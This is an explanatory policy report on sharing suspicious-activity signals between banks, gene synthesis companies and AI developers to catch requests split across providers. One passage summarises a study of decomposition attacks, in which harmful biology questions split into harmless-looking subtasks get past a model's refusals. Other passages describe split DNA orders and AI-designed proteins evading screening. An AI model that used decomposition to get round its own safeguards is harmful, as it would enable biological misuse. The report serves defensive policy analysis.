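# Sharing suspicious-activity signals between institutions to catch requests split across providers

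## How a request split across providers escapes separate checks

In this report, a provider is a business that screens customers' requests and refuses or reports some of them, such as a bank, a gene synthesis company (which makes DNA to order) or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) models. A provider usually sees only the requests it receives, not those the same customer makes elsewhere. Someone who expects a refusal can therefore split one request or transaction across several providers so that none sees the whole.

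One possible remedy is pooled detection, in which providers combine their signals to find misuse. A signal is any information that suggests misuse, such as an account identifier, an order, a flagged request or a description of a technique. People disagree about whether pooled detection would work for AI and how far the law allows it. Cash is the easiest case to follow because it only involves adding up amounts.

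### Three deposits of $9,000

Suppose a woman has $27,000 in cash and wants no report of it to reach the US government. US banks must report any cash deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000, according to *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Depositing the whole sum at one bank would trigger a report, so she deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on the same afternoon, and none of them is required to file one.

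Using three branches of a single bank would have worked less well for her. Under a neighbouring regulation, the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank counts all its domestic branches as one institution. If it knows that several cash deposits on one business day come from the same person, it must treat them as a single transaction. The regulation does not require the bank to include that person's deposits at another bank, which it would not normally know about.

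She has still broken the law, because breaking up cash transactions to avoid a legal reporting threshold is an offence in itself, called structuring. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines it in a list of answers for banks as covering transactions "at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". A customer can therefore commit the offence even if no single bank takes in more than $10,000, but each bank only has to add up the cash transactions at its own branches.

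Banks have a second duty, which depends on suspicion and has a lower threshold. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN, if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed it to evade the reporting rules. Each of the three deposits is large enough, but each bank sees only one of them and so has no reason to suspect the customer. According to FinCEN, a deposit near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and many honest businesses deposit that much after a busy weekend. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday at the same bank. Even with two deposits to look at, the bank should not assume structuring, and should examine the account's history and the nature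 of the transactions before it decides.

Together, the three records show three deposits under one name in one afternoon, each a little under the limit, totaling $27,000. That pattern would give a bank grounds to ask about the deposits, which none of them had alone. It does not prove structuring, because structuring depends on the customer's purpose and she may have had an ordinary reason for using three banks. FinCEN could in principle combine the records, since it receives SARs from every bank, but here no bank has cause to file one.

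Even the combined sheet depends on linking, which means establishing that records held in different places concern the same person or group. Here, somebody has to establish that the three depositors are the same woman. Banks identify their customers, which makes this easier. But if she sends two friends to the second and third banks, the names no longer match, even though the definition of structuring still covers people who act together.

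Congress may raise the $10,000 reporting threshold. An amendment to the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would set it at $30,000, and she could then take all her cash to one bank without a report. The committee sent an amended bill to the full House in March, according to the printed text of U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026). In September the Treasury was still only considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A higher threshold would let a person deposit more cash unreported, but it would not prevent splitting, which works against any threshold that each bank applies alone.

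### DNA fragments and AI subtasks

Gene synthesis companies receive a sequence from a customer, make the molecule and ship it. Many screen orders for sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences that screening rules treat as potentially dangerous. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) applies the term chiefly to sequences whose closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, and recommends adding other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the company should check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

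A split order is an order for synthetic DNA divided into fragments, often among several companies, that the buyer can assemble after delivery. It exploits the same weakness as in the cash case. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that companies' systems evaluate individual orders "rather than aggregate intent". A single company can partly address this, much as a bank can by adding up activity across its branches. HHS guidance encourages each company to screen all of a customer's orders together and check whether overlapping pieces would join into a sequence of concern. For sequences split among several companies, the guidance only encourages the industry to develop secure ways of detecting them.

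With AI models, the same manoeuvre is called decomposition, which means dividing a harmful task into subtasks that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies a person with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that lacks this safeguard and runs on the person's own computer. The capable model answers the harmless-looking parts, and the weak one combines the answers where no developer can monitor it. On a set of biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly and about half the time under decomposition.

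In those tests, a single capable model received all the subtasks for a given question, so its developer had the whole series on its own servers. Brown and colleagues propose a defence in which the developer keeps a running history of each user's requests and looks for misuse in the series as a whole. This requires a stable account or identifier for each user. If a person splits the requests between accounts with three developers, each developer has only part of the history, and no common account links the parts so that anyone could reassemble them.

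The three cases look alike so far, but they differ in what links the pieces, and that difference matters a good deal for whether pooling signals could work.

Once somebody has linked the depositors, they can add up the deposits and compare the total with the legal threshold. The difficult parts are linking the depositors and, later, proving their purpose.

DNA fragments overlap. If the end of one fragment repeats the beginning of the next, software can align them, read off the longer sequence and compare it with the list of sequences of concern. Cash deposits are linked by name, so three deposits of $9,000 under three names look unrelated, but overlapping fragments ordered under three names can be linked partly by their content. This requires someone to be able to compare the fragments, and customers may regard their sequences as trade secrets.

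AI subtasks do not add up to a total, and they need not overlap. In a harmless case, one model translates a letter, a second explains a tax form and a third writes a short computer script. These may be three steps in one person's project or unrelated tasks for three strangers, and nothing in the requests shows which. If they are connected, it is by a purpose that only the person asking knows. A reviewer with all three requests would have to link them to one person and then guess that purpose from material that innocent users produce all day. The reviewer could also mistake unrelated requests for a plan, since some will appear connected when enough of them are compared.

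### What providers could tell one another

A proposal to "share signals" can mean sending anything from a general warning to a copy of the customer database. It helps to distinguish four kinds of information.

| What a provider shares | Bank | Gene synthesis company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | How customers are spreading cash among banks | How buyers are dividing orders | How users are disguising a task |
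| Identity of a suspected actor | Name or account number | Customer's name or delivery address | Account identifier or payment details |
| Individual flagged event | Date, amount and parties of one deposit | One order that raised an alarm in screening | One request that a filter caught |
| Complete records | All transactions | All orders, with their sequences | All conversations |

Sharing information about techniques reveals the least about customers. One of the three banks could warn the others that people in town have begun splitting cash deposits among banks, without disclosing any customer's name or balance. A teller who had seen the warning might ask where the $9,000 came from, but would not learn of the other two deposits unless the customer revealed them.

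A provider that receives a customer's identity can search its own files for that person. If the first bank suspects the woman and passes on her name, each of the others can look her up and find another $9,000. But this works only if the first bank already suspects her. She split the money to avoid suspicion, and if she succeeded, the bank has no reason to send her name. Sharing a name can also do more harm, because all three banks may then treat her as a suspect on one bank's judgement, even if her cash comes from a legitimate business such as a busy restaurant.

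Sharing individual flagged events avoids part of this problem, because a provider can flag an event on much weaker grounds than it would need to accuse a person. Suppose the three banks flag every cash deposit between $8,000 and $10,000 and share the date, amount and depositor. Each flag means little alone, but combining the three reveals the total. The shared data also includes every honest customer who deposited $9,000 that week.

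US secrecy rules draw a line through the middle of such an exchange. A bank may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists. But it may discuss the underlying facts with other banks, including the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, as regulators confirmed in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). So the second bank can learn of the first bank's $9,000 deposit and cannot learn whether the first bank reported it. (The statement concerns the secrecy of SARs. Privacy law is a separate matter.)

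For DNA, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 2026, would mainly share information about events. Companies would submit information about orders for "potential sequences of concern", in a form that preserves privacy, to a central mechanism for detecting split orders. Much depends on how regulators interpret "potential", since a fragment too small to match anything might never be reported. ARI proposes that the government build or encourage a shared database that would also cover identities, with customer profiles as well as flagged sequences.

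Only sharing complete records would bring together pieces that no provider has flagged. If the woman had deposited $2,700 at each of ten banks, a rule that flags deposits above $8,000 would have caught nothing, and only a full comparison of the banks' records would show the total. But nearly all of the shared records would concern people who have done nothing wrong. For an AI developer, they would include whatever users have confided to the model.

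A flagged event with the name removed may expose a customer less than the name alone would. For DNA, it may still be useful, because fragments can be aligned without names. This kind of sharing is less promising for AI, because good decomposition produces subtasks that, like the ten small deposits, no filter catches. If that is typical, the splits that matter most would be detectable only through the kind of sharing that reduces privacy the most.

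Sharing also brings legal risk, since a customer might sue if one provider wrongly describes them to another as a suspect. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions from liability. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act provides one for US financial institutions that share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, as FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes.

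### Five positions

Supporters of a safe harbour want the law to protect providers that share suspicions about customers, as it already does for banks. Others want providers to follow the model of gene synthesis companies by agreeing on common standards and then each screening their own orders. AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about threats but keep customer records to themselves. Another proposal is for an intermediary to match different providers' records without disclosing them to anyone. Opponents think competitors should not exchange suspicions about their customers at all.

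These positions differ on four questions. Would pooled signals reveal a split AI request, given that only a purpose connects its parts? Does antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, obstruct sharing? Does privacy law obstruct it? Would rival companies trust one another enough to share anything useful?

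## The case for a legal safe harbour: how banks share suspicions under section 314(b)

A fraudster who loses an account at one bank can open one at another, which won't know what the first bank found. FinCEN made this point in June 2026 when it urged banks to share more information. Scams happen quickly, and the people behind them are often repeat offenders who move between institutions to avoid detection, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026).

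A bank that shares a suspicion about a customer with another bank risks a lawsuit from that customer. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, removes much of that risk for banks that choose to share suspicions of terrorist activity or money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime).

Bank associations support section 314(b) and want it broadened. The Clearing House (2017) asked the government to clarify and expand it. After FinCEN issued new guidance in 2026, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large, regional and foreign banks in the United States, called on Congress and other agencies to go further and set out a clear safe harbour (American Banker, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The government has much the same interest. When it announced the guidance, the U.S. Treasury put Americans' fraud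 losses at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and noted that financial institutions are often the first to see suspicious activity.

### Who may share, and on what conditions

The eCFR regulation *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* limits participation to financial institutions that must run a programme against money laundering. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the kinds that qualify, including banks, casinos, insurers, securities brokers and dealers in precious metals. A casino can therefore share suspicions with a bank about a gambler who is a customer of both. AI developers and gene synthesis companies are not on the list, so a similar protection for them would take a new law.

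An institution must register with FinCEN before sharing anything, and must renew the registration every year. It must also take reasonable steps to check that the other party has registered, by consulting FinCEN's list or asking the other party.

The recipient may use the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to meet its other duties under the same rules. It may not use the information for other purposes, such as marketing. The permission about accounts affects customers most, since a bank can turn someone away because another bank suspects them. The safe harbour also protects banks that do not tell the customer about the exchange, so the customer may never learn why they were refused.

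Each participant must keep the information secure and confidential, and the procedures it already follows under federal privacy law are enough to meet this requirement. An institution loses the safe harbour to the extent that it fails to register, check the other party, or respect the limits on use and security. Sharing without the safe harbour is not necessarily illegal, but the institution could not rely on section 314(b) as a defence if a customer sued.

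The regulation sets no standard of accuracy for the information banks share. In *Heard it Through the FI Portal*, Compliance Alliance encourages banks to use section 314(b) but warns them against treating it as "a rumor mill with a safe harbor".

Banks can share in pairs, or they can form an association, which registers in the same way. Every member must be an eligible financial institution, but according to FinCEN's 2020 fact sheet, the organiser need not be. A software company can therefore build and run a platform for a group of banks. The group does not have to incorporate, since a contract among the members is enough. A platform helps when a bank does not know which other institution has the information it needs, because the bank can ask every member at once instead of guessing whom to ask.

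### One enquiry between two banks

The woman who deposited $9,000 in cash at each of three banks, say Northside, Riverside and Hilltop, on one afternoon gives none of them grounds for suspicion if she behaves normally. But suppose she asks the teller at Northside how much cash she can deposit before somebody has to fill in a form. Two days later, she transfers the $9,000 to an account at Riverside.

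The teller mentions the question to a colleague who investigates suspicious activity. The investigator looks at the account and finds a new customer, a cash deposit just under the limit and a quick transfer out. The customer may be hiding where the cash came from, which would make this possible money laundering. Under FinCEN's standard in 2020, a bank needed only a "reasonable basis to believe" that the activity may involve laundering, and it could share information before reaching a firm conclusion.

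The investigator can see from the transfer which bank to ask. Riverside is on FinCEN's list, so Northside may send it the woman's name, her account number, the dates and amounts, and the reason for the enquiry, by telephone or in writing. Northside asks whether she has deposited cash at Riverside too.

Riverside does not have to answer. If it looks, it finds a $9,000 cash deposit made the same afternoon as Northside's and two incoming transfers of $9,000, one from Northside and one from Hilltop. All $27,000 has ended up in a single account. Northside had no way to see that account, and Riverside had no particular reason to look at it before.

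Riverside can send back those facts, but it can't say whether it has filed a SAR about her, which is probably what Northside most wants to know. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that SARs are kept secret because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence, move the money or flee. The rule can be awkward to follow in practice, since an investigator who replies "we dealt with her last month" has arguably revealed that a report exists.

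The exchange may also clear her. Riverside might know that she has just sold her late father's furniture to three dealers who all paid in cash, and that she is gathering the money to pay for his funeral. In 2020, FinCEN listed this as a benefit of sharing, since a bank with more information may decide that no report is necessary.

Under the regulation, a bank that has reason to suspect money laundering as a result of shared information must file a SAR. Asking another bank for information is voluntary, but the answer can create this legal duty, which may make some compliance departments less eager to ask. Northside and Riverside can each file a report or file one together. Banks preparing a joint SAR may discuss it freely with each other, which is the only real exception to the secrecy between them. If they file together, FinCEN receives a single account of the whole $27,000. It encourages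 the banks to note in the text that section 314(b) helped.

If the customer had not asked a teller a careless question, Northside would have had nothing to send, because the regulation covers information about activities that an institution *suspects*. A bank that uploaded every cash deposit below $10,000 so that others could look for matches would find it hard to argue that it suspected all those customers. The safe harbour therefore helps most when someone splitting transactions has already made a small mistake that raised suspicion. A law for AI developers with the same condition would protect a developer that reported a suspicious user to its competitors, but it would not obviously protect the exchange of harmless-looking subtasks that no developer had flagged.

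### What the 2026 fact sheet clarified

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet with a longer one, though much of the new text repeats the old. Banks had hesitated to share information about fraud because they were unsure whether the safe harbour covered it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026).

| | 2020 fact sheet | 2026 fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
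| Suspected fraud | Fraud is among the crimes whose proceeds people launder; the bank needs a reasonable basis to think laundering may be involved | Suspicion of fraud is enough |
| Attempted transactions | Covered | Covered |
| Types of data | No restriction; examples are video footage and IP addresses | No restriction; further examples include device numbers, locations and alerts from monitoring software |
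| Sharing in real time | Not mentioned | Covered |
| People who are not the recipient's customers | Not addressed | Covered |
| Foreign institutions | Not addressed | Covered if the recipient meets the US definition and has registered |

Speed matters more for fraud than for structuring. The woman's $27,000 will probably still be traceable next week. But suppose a man believes he is talking to his bank's security team and sends his savings to an account he added as a payee ten minutes earlier. The account belongs to a money mule, someone who moves stolen funds for a scammer, and it will be empty by evening. If the man's bank calls the mule's bank at once, the money may still be there. FinCEN's examples of warning signs that banks can share include a new payee followed by a large transfer, several accounts with the same identifying details, and logins to one account from distant places.

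Permission to share alerts from monitoring software could help banks detect activity split across providers. By pooling alerts, banks might connect the three $9,000 deposits even if the customer made no mistake. How far they could go with this is uncertain. McDermott notes that the freedom to share any type of data applies only when the bank meets the other requirements, which still include having a suspicion.

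Riverside also no longer needs any connection to the person. A bank may send a warning to institutions where, as far as it knows, the suspect has no account, and they may load the details into their monitoring systems and watch for the suspect. *Beyond AML* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes this as a way for banks to act before they are directly affected. This helps when activity is split across banks, because the first bank to become suspicious often cannot tell where the other pieces are. It also sends the names of possibly innocent people to many more institutions.

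A bank may share information with an overseas affiliate for purposes that US anti-money-laundering law permits, but according to Sidley the safe harbour applies only if the affiliate counts as a financial institution under the US regulation. Many foreign banks will not, so the arrangement may only partly cover a launderer who splits money between New York and Dubai.

Participation remains voluntary, though regulators now encourage it more openly. In July the FDIC (2026), which insures deposits and supervises many US banks, encouraged institutions to join the programme. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave similar encouragement (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*). Sidley expects that examiners may begin to ask banks whether their sharing policies are too narrow, which might make joining feel less optional.

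### Whether the protection extends to fraud

Congress wrote section 314(b) for terrorist activity and money laundering, and the part of the regulation that permits sharing does not use the word "fraud". FinCEN still interprets it to cover suspected fraud, because money laundering includes certain transactions with the proceeds of "specified unlawful activity", a list of crimes in federal law that includes mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. A bank that suspects a transaction involves the proceeds of fraud, or furthers or conceals a fraudulent scheme, therefore has grounds to suspect possible money laundering. It does not have to identify particular stolen dollars that someone is laundering.

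Daniel Stipano of the law firm Davis Polk, who previously spent over three decades in the Comptroller's office, is not sure that this would hold up. He told American Banker that the safe harbour covers suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself. It "has never been tested judicially", he added, so nobody knows whether a court would accept FinCEN's interpretation. He also pointed out that a customer who believes a bank wrongly disclosed personal information can always sue. The bank may then win the case by relying on the safe harbour.

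Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, was more positive in the same article. He thought the fact sheet stated the position unambiguously, gave legal reasons for it, and left banks with fewer excuses to stay out. But he accepted that guidance does not bind the way a statute or regulation does. A later administration could also rewrite it.

FinCEN's reading looks strongest for cases like the mule account, where the mule is moving the proceeds of a fraud to put them out of reach. That is close to textbook laundering. The argument is weaker when a customer refuses a scammer's request for money, because the attempted fraud has produced no proceeds to launder yet. FinCEN could answer that the regulation covers activities that "may involve possible" laundering, and that a scammer who keeps trying will eventually have money to move. This is reasonable, but it depends on a broad reading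 of the permission, and a judge might prefer a narrow one if the plaintiff is sympathetic.

The interpretation does have precedent. In 2009 FinCEN gave mortgage fraud as an example of something institutions could share information about, and in 2020 it listed fraud against individuals, organisations and governments among the relevant crimes. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Provides New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2020) notes that the term "money laundering" covers a broad array of illicit behaviour. Stipano himself called the 2026 version largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position. Still, FinCEN has explained the provision in 2009, 2016, 2020 and 2026, which suggests that each earlier explanation left banks unsure.

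A ruling against FinCEN would affect a large part of the programme. Less than half of what banks share under it relates to money laundering or terrorist financing, by FinCEN's own count, and most of it is about fraud, according to Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*. Some of that could lose its protection. The Bank Policy Institute's request for legislation is easier to understand in this light, since its members already rely on an interpretation that Congress could confirm in a sentence or two. (Whether the immunity would also cover a claim under antitrust law is a separate question.)

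### How much banks use it

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* has figures for the year to September 2025, before the new fact sheet came out. They can be compared with FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2023.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 7,790 | more than 7,200 |
| Institutions that cited 314(b) in a SAR | more than 1,300 | more than 1,690 |
| The same, as a share of those registered | about 17% | about 23% |
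| SARs that cited 314(b) | more than 26,400 | more than 65,480 |
| All SARs | 4.6 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of SARs that cited 314(b) | about 0.6% | about 1.4% |

The number of reports that mention section 314(b) grew about two and a half times in two years, while the number of registered institutions fell. The institutions that share information seem to be doing so more often. The average institution that cited the provision did so in about 20 reports in fiscal 2023 and about 39 in fiscal 2025. More than three-quarters of registered institutions did not cite it at all in 2025.

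The number of institutions registered for voluntary sharing is about half the 13,887 involved in FinCEN's requests under section 314(a), which obliges institutions to search their files for people whom law enforcement names. The two groups may not overlap exactly, but this may be a fairer comparison than one with the roughly 335,000 institutions and others that file reports with FinCEN. Registered institutions make up about 2% of those filers, but that figure makes the programme look smaller than it is, because some of the filers could not join.

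These figures measure use and are little guide to how many crimes are caught. Mentioning section 314(b) in a report is optional, so a bank may include it in a report that nobody reads or omit it from one that leads to a conviction. An exchange of information that clears a customer produces no SAR, so it does not appear in the figures. Part of the growth since 2023 may come from more banks starting to mention section 314(b) in their reports.

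According to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal 2025 whom it could link to reports that institutions had filed, but FinCEN does not say how many of those arrests involved sharing between banks. Of 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual law enforcement awards, 14 had used section 314(a) and five had used an international network of financial intelligence units. FinCEN gives no number for section 314(b). That provision may have helped in several of them, since a bank's enquiry to another bank would not be counted separately from the SAR that followed. But these figures do not show that section 314(b) catches criminals who would otherwise have escaped.

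It is just as hard to establish how often banks answer one another. Sattler (2026), writing for a company that sells fraud-detection software, describes institutions that use the programme slowly or not at all and others that reply too late for the answer to be useful. He gives no figures, and his employer has an interest in selling a faster alternative. His complaint is still plausible, because the law doesn't require the recipient to reply or set a deadline for doing so. Northside has to deal with its suspicion whether or not Riverside helps, and helping would take up a Riverside investigator's time on what may turn out to be somebody else's problem.

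The programme has also moved away from its origins in counter-terrorism. In fiscal 2025, more than 65,480 reports cited the provision, and a little over 80 of them, or about one in 800, concerned terrorism.

### Singapore's shared platform

Singapore has tried a more centralised version. On April 1, 2024, its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC, a platform on which banks can share information about suspicious customers. The law that authorises the sharing and sets its safeguards came into force the same day (Devaraj and Wong, 2024, *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). MAS built COSMIC to address the problem this report covers, in which criminals open or control accounts at several banks and rely on each bank not knowing what happens at the others (MAS, 2024).

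COSMIC began with six large commercial banks and covered three kinds of risk: misuse of companies and other legal entities, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. COSMIC's scope was therefore much narrower than that of section 314(b), which thousands of institutions can use for any suspected laundering. Its legal footing is firmer, because Singapore's parliament passed legislation specifically for the platform.

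Singapore's government also has more direct access to the information. In the United States, banks exchange facts privately, and FinCEN sees what they choose or are required to report. In Singapore, the office that receives suspicious transaction reports can view and use what banks put on COSMIC, according to Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*. Investigators there don't have to wait for two banks to agree that they have found something, but a customer's details reach a government office earlier, when the suspicion may be weak.

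Sharing was voluntary at the start, but MAS planned to make parts of it compulsory later (Rahmat Lim, *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*). Compulsory sharing would deal with banks that never reply, but it might also lead banks to post doubtful cases to be safe, which would make useful warnings harder to find.

By August 2026, MAS was satisfied enough with the results to announce that it would add more banks and more kinds of risk within two years. Fintech News Singapore reported that banks had filed additional suspicious transaction reports and closed a significant number of suspicious accounts because of what they learned, and that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had recognised the platform's effectiveness. The article gives no figures for these results. MAS also wants to guard against undue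 "de-risking", in which banks drop customers to avoid trouble without establishing that they have done anything wrong. A count of closed accounts would not show how many belonged to innocent customers, such as a small importer whose invoices looked strange to two banks.

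## The case for common standards with separate screening: gene synthesis companies

A gene synthesis company that refuses a customer has no safe harbour like section 314(b), and it seldom warns its competitors. The industry has mostly relied on common standards instead. If every company applies the same strict checks to orders and customers, a customer whom one company refuses should also fail the next company's checks, without either company needing to see the other's records.

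Suppose a man with no laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus. The company's software flags the order, and an employee asks him who oversees biosafety at his institution. He stops replying and sends the order to another company. If the companies were banks, the first could have called the second with his name. Under common standards, the first company doesn't contact the second, but the second company's software flags the same gene, and an employee there asks him the same question, which he still can't answer.

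Honest customers gain from this arrangement. Their sequences stay with the company that makes the DNA, which matters because a sequence may be the most valuable thing a small biotechnology firm owns. If one company wrongly suspects a researcher, the others will judge her for themselves rather than refuse her on a competitor's word.

A split order is harder to stop. When the man divides the gene among five companies, separate screening works only if each company recognises its own piece as part of the virus and questions him because of that piece alone. In a test with 38 companies, nearly all failed to do at least one of these.

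### How competitors came to share a protocol

Pooling information about orders was one of the earliest ideas for making synthetic DNA safer. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, RAND Corporation, 2026).

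Some gene synthesis companies were already screening orders voluntarily, and in 2006 seven of them formed a consortium to harmonise their practices, partly to head off badly designed regulation. They worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In the summer of 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London, after taking scientists' advice on making the order as harmless as possible. He reported that many companies did not screen their orders, or did not always do so.

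Screening costs money because software also flags harmless orders, which a trained biologist then has to review. In 2009 an association founded by German companies was finishing a code of conduct that required this expert review. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a faster and cheaper method that compared orders with a preselected list and left out the human reviewer. Critics considered it weaker than what many companies already did, and its proponents withdrew it by September. The dispute shows why companies need a common standard. Without one, a company that checks less can charge less than its more careful competitors.

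In November 2009, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five had most of the world's gene synthesis capacity at the time, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report on workshops that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) held with companies, officials and researchers. In IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders invited the rest of the industry to adopt their approach. The consortium has since grown to more than 40 companies, according to Twist Bioscience, an American manufacturer of synthetic DNA.

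### What the protocol requires

The IGSC published the current version of its Harmonized Screening Protocol, 3.0, in September 2024. Like the original, it covers sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusing and reporting orders, and compliance with the law.

Members compare the DNA sequence in each order, and the proteins it would encode, with the Regulated Pathogen Database, which the IGSC compiles from official lists of dangerous organisms, and with a public reference collection such as GenBank. Under the IGSC's 2009 procedure, a human expert reviews any match to a potential pathogen or toxin, then accepts the order, rejects it or asks for further checks on the customer.

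Every customer names an institution and provides a shipping address and contact details, and the company looks up the customer's name in national databases. A customer who wants a regulated sequence must also explain its intended use, and the company verifies the customer independently. Since 2017, members have committed to supply these sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. Version 3.0 adds advice on judging whether a customer is legitimate, such as considering whether the person seems knowledgeable and consistent, which takes an employee who understands the research. Members also refuse to sell DNA from regulated pathogens, even in fragments, to resellers that won't identify the final users.

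Members must keep the result of every sequence screening for at least eight years, while HHS asks for three and recommends eight. If investigators later suspected a split order, they could reconstruct it from each company's records. At present that would probably happen only after something had gone wrong, because nobody routinely compares the companies' records as orders come in.

Weak enforcement is a serious problem for this position, which depends on every company applying the same checks. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (EBRC, 2022) reports that a company must show it can screen before it joins but is not retested afterwards. Three years later, EBRC reported that companies could not measure how well their screening systems performed. Epstein and colleagues summarise interviews with 18 companies, which differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored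 it.

The industry has been trying to narrow these differences. In 2024 a group of IGSC members completed a collection of test sequences, the "Bronze Standard", by running them through four developers' screening tools and recording where the tools disagreed. If one tool flags a sequence that the others pass, its developer can reconsider, and staff may have one less false alarm to investigate. In October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft, IDT and Twist reported that proteins designed with AI could get past some screening tools. The team helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the patched screening flagged 97% of the dangerous orders.

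These are all examples of sharing techniques, which the US government has encouraged. ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*, which accompanied the 2023 HHS guidance, asks companies and their consortia to share screening methods where appropriate. Companies are much less willing to share the names of people who place suspicious orders.

### Whom a member tells about a refused customer

Under the protocol's rules on refusing and reporting orders, reports go to the authorities. When the IGSC launched, it announced that members could refuse an order and notify the authorities. In the United States this usually means the FBI, which has weapons of mass destruction coordinators in field offices around the country.

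Members can also pass information to one another, but EBRC says the IGSC's mechanism for this is "very rarely used" because companies are reluctant to share customer information with other companies. Banks, by contrast, mention exchanges under section 314(b) in tens of thousands of reports a year.

This reluctance influenced policy as early as 2010, when the U.S. Government rejected a suggestion for a list of approved customers. Officials thought it would need updating too often, and companies would have had to share their customer lists to compile it.

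Reports to the FBI could make up for some of this. If five companies each reported the same customer, an agent could connect the reports. EBRC considers law enforcement well placed to notice such trends. But the FBI has no computer models for finding split orders, and it sees only what companies choose to report.

Their choices vary widely. Participants in EBRC's workshops disagreed about what to do when a customer stops replying, as the man with no laboratory did. Some considered this a red flag and wanted the FBI to know, since the customer might be looking for a company that would fill the order without asking questions. Others pointed out that people miss emails or lose interest in one sequence in a large order. Companies also worry that a reputation for calling the FBI would drive away legitimate customers.

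A company that is unsure about an order can discuss it with its local coordinator without naming the customer. This may help the company decide, but it gives the coordinator little to match with a report from elsewhere. Participants also considered having a third party compile orders from many companies, but they doubted that companies would give confidential information even to a third party.

### Fragments from 36 of 38 companies

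The best evidence on how separate screening handles split orders comes from *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026). The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ordered DNA fragments from 38 companies with law enforcement's knowledge. The fragments came from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and from the gene for the toxin ricin.

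Both are select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that nobody in the United States may possess without federal authorisation. The rules cover intact DNA that could produce the agent but not the fragments, so the orders were legal. The researchers designed the orders so that a company following the US guidance then in force should have detected them.

Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped fragments, together supplying enough to make up the intact sequences several times over. The researchers used harmless equivalents to confirm that the pieces would fit together, and did not make the dangerous versions. Only one company that shipped asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked about ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment.

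The two accounts leave unclear how many of the companies belonged to the IGSC. Edison and colleagues report that 24 of 25 companies outside the consortium shipped, as did 12 of 13 "additional providers", whose membership they do not state. If all 13 were members, 12 members shipped. Epstein and colleagues write that twelve "of these companies" were members, which could refer to the 36 that shipped or to all 38. If they mean the 36, the two accounts agree. If they mean all 38, the researchers tested 12 members, and 11 or 12 of them shipped. At most one member did not ship under either reading, so the uncertainty makes little difference to the result.

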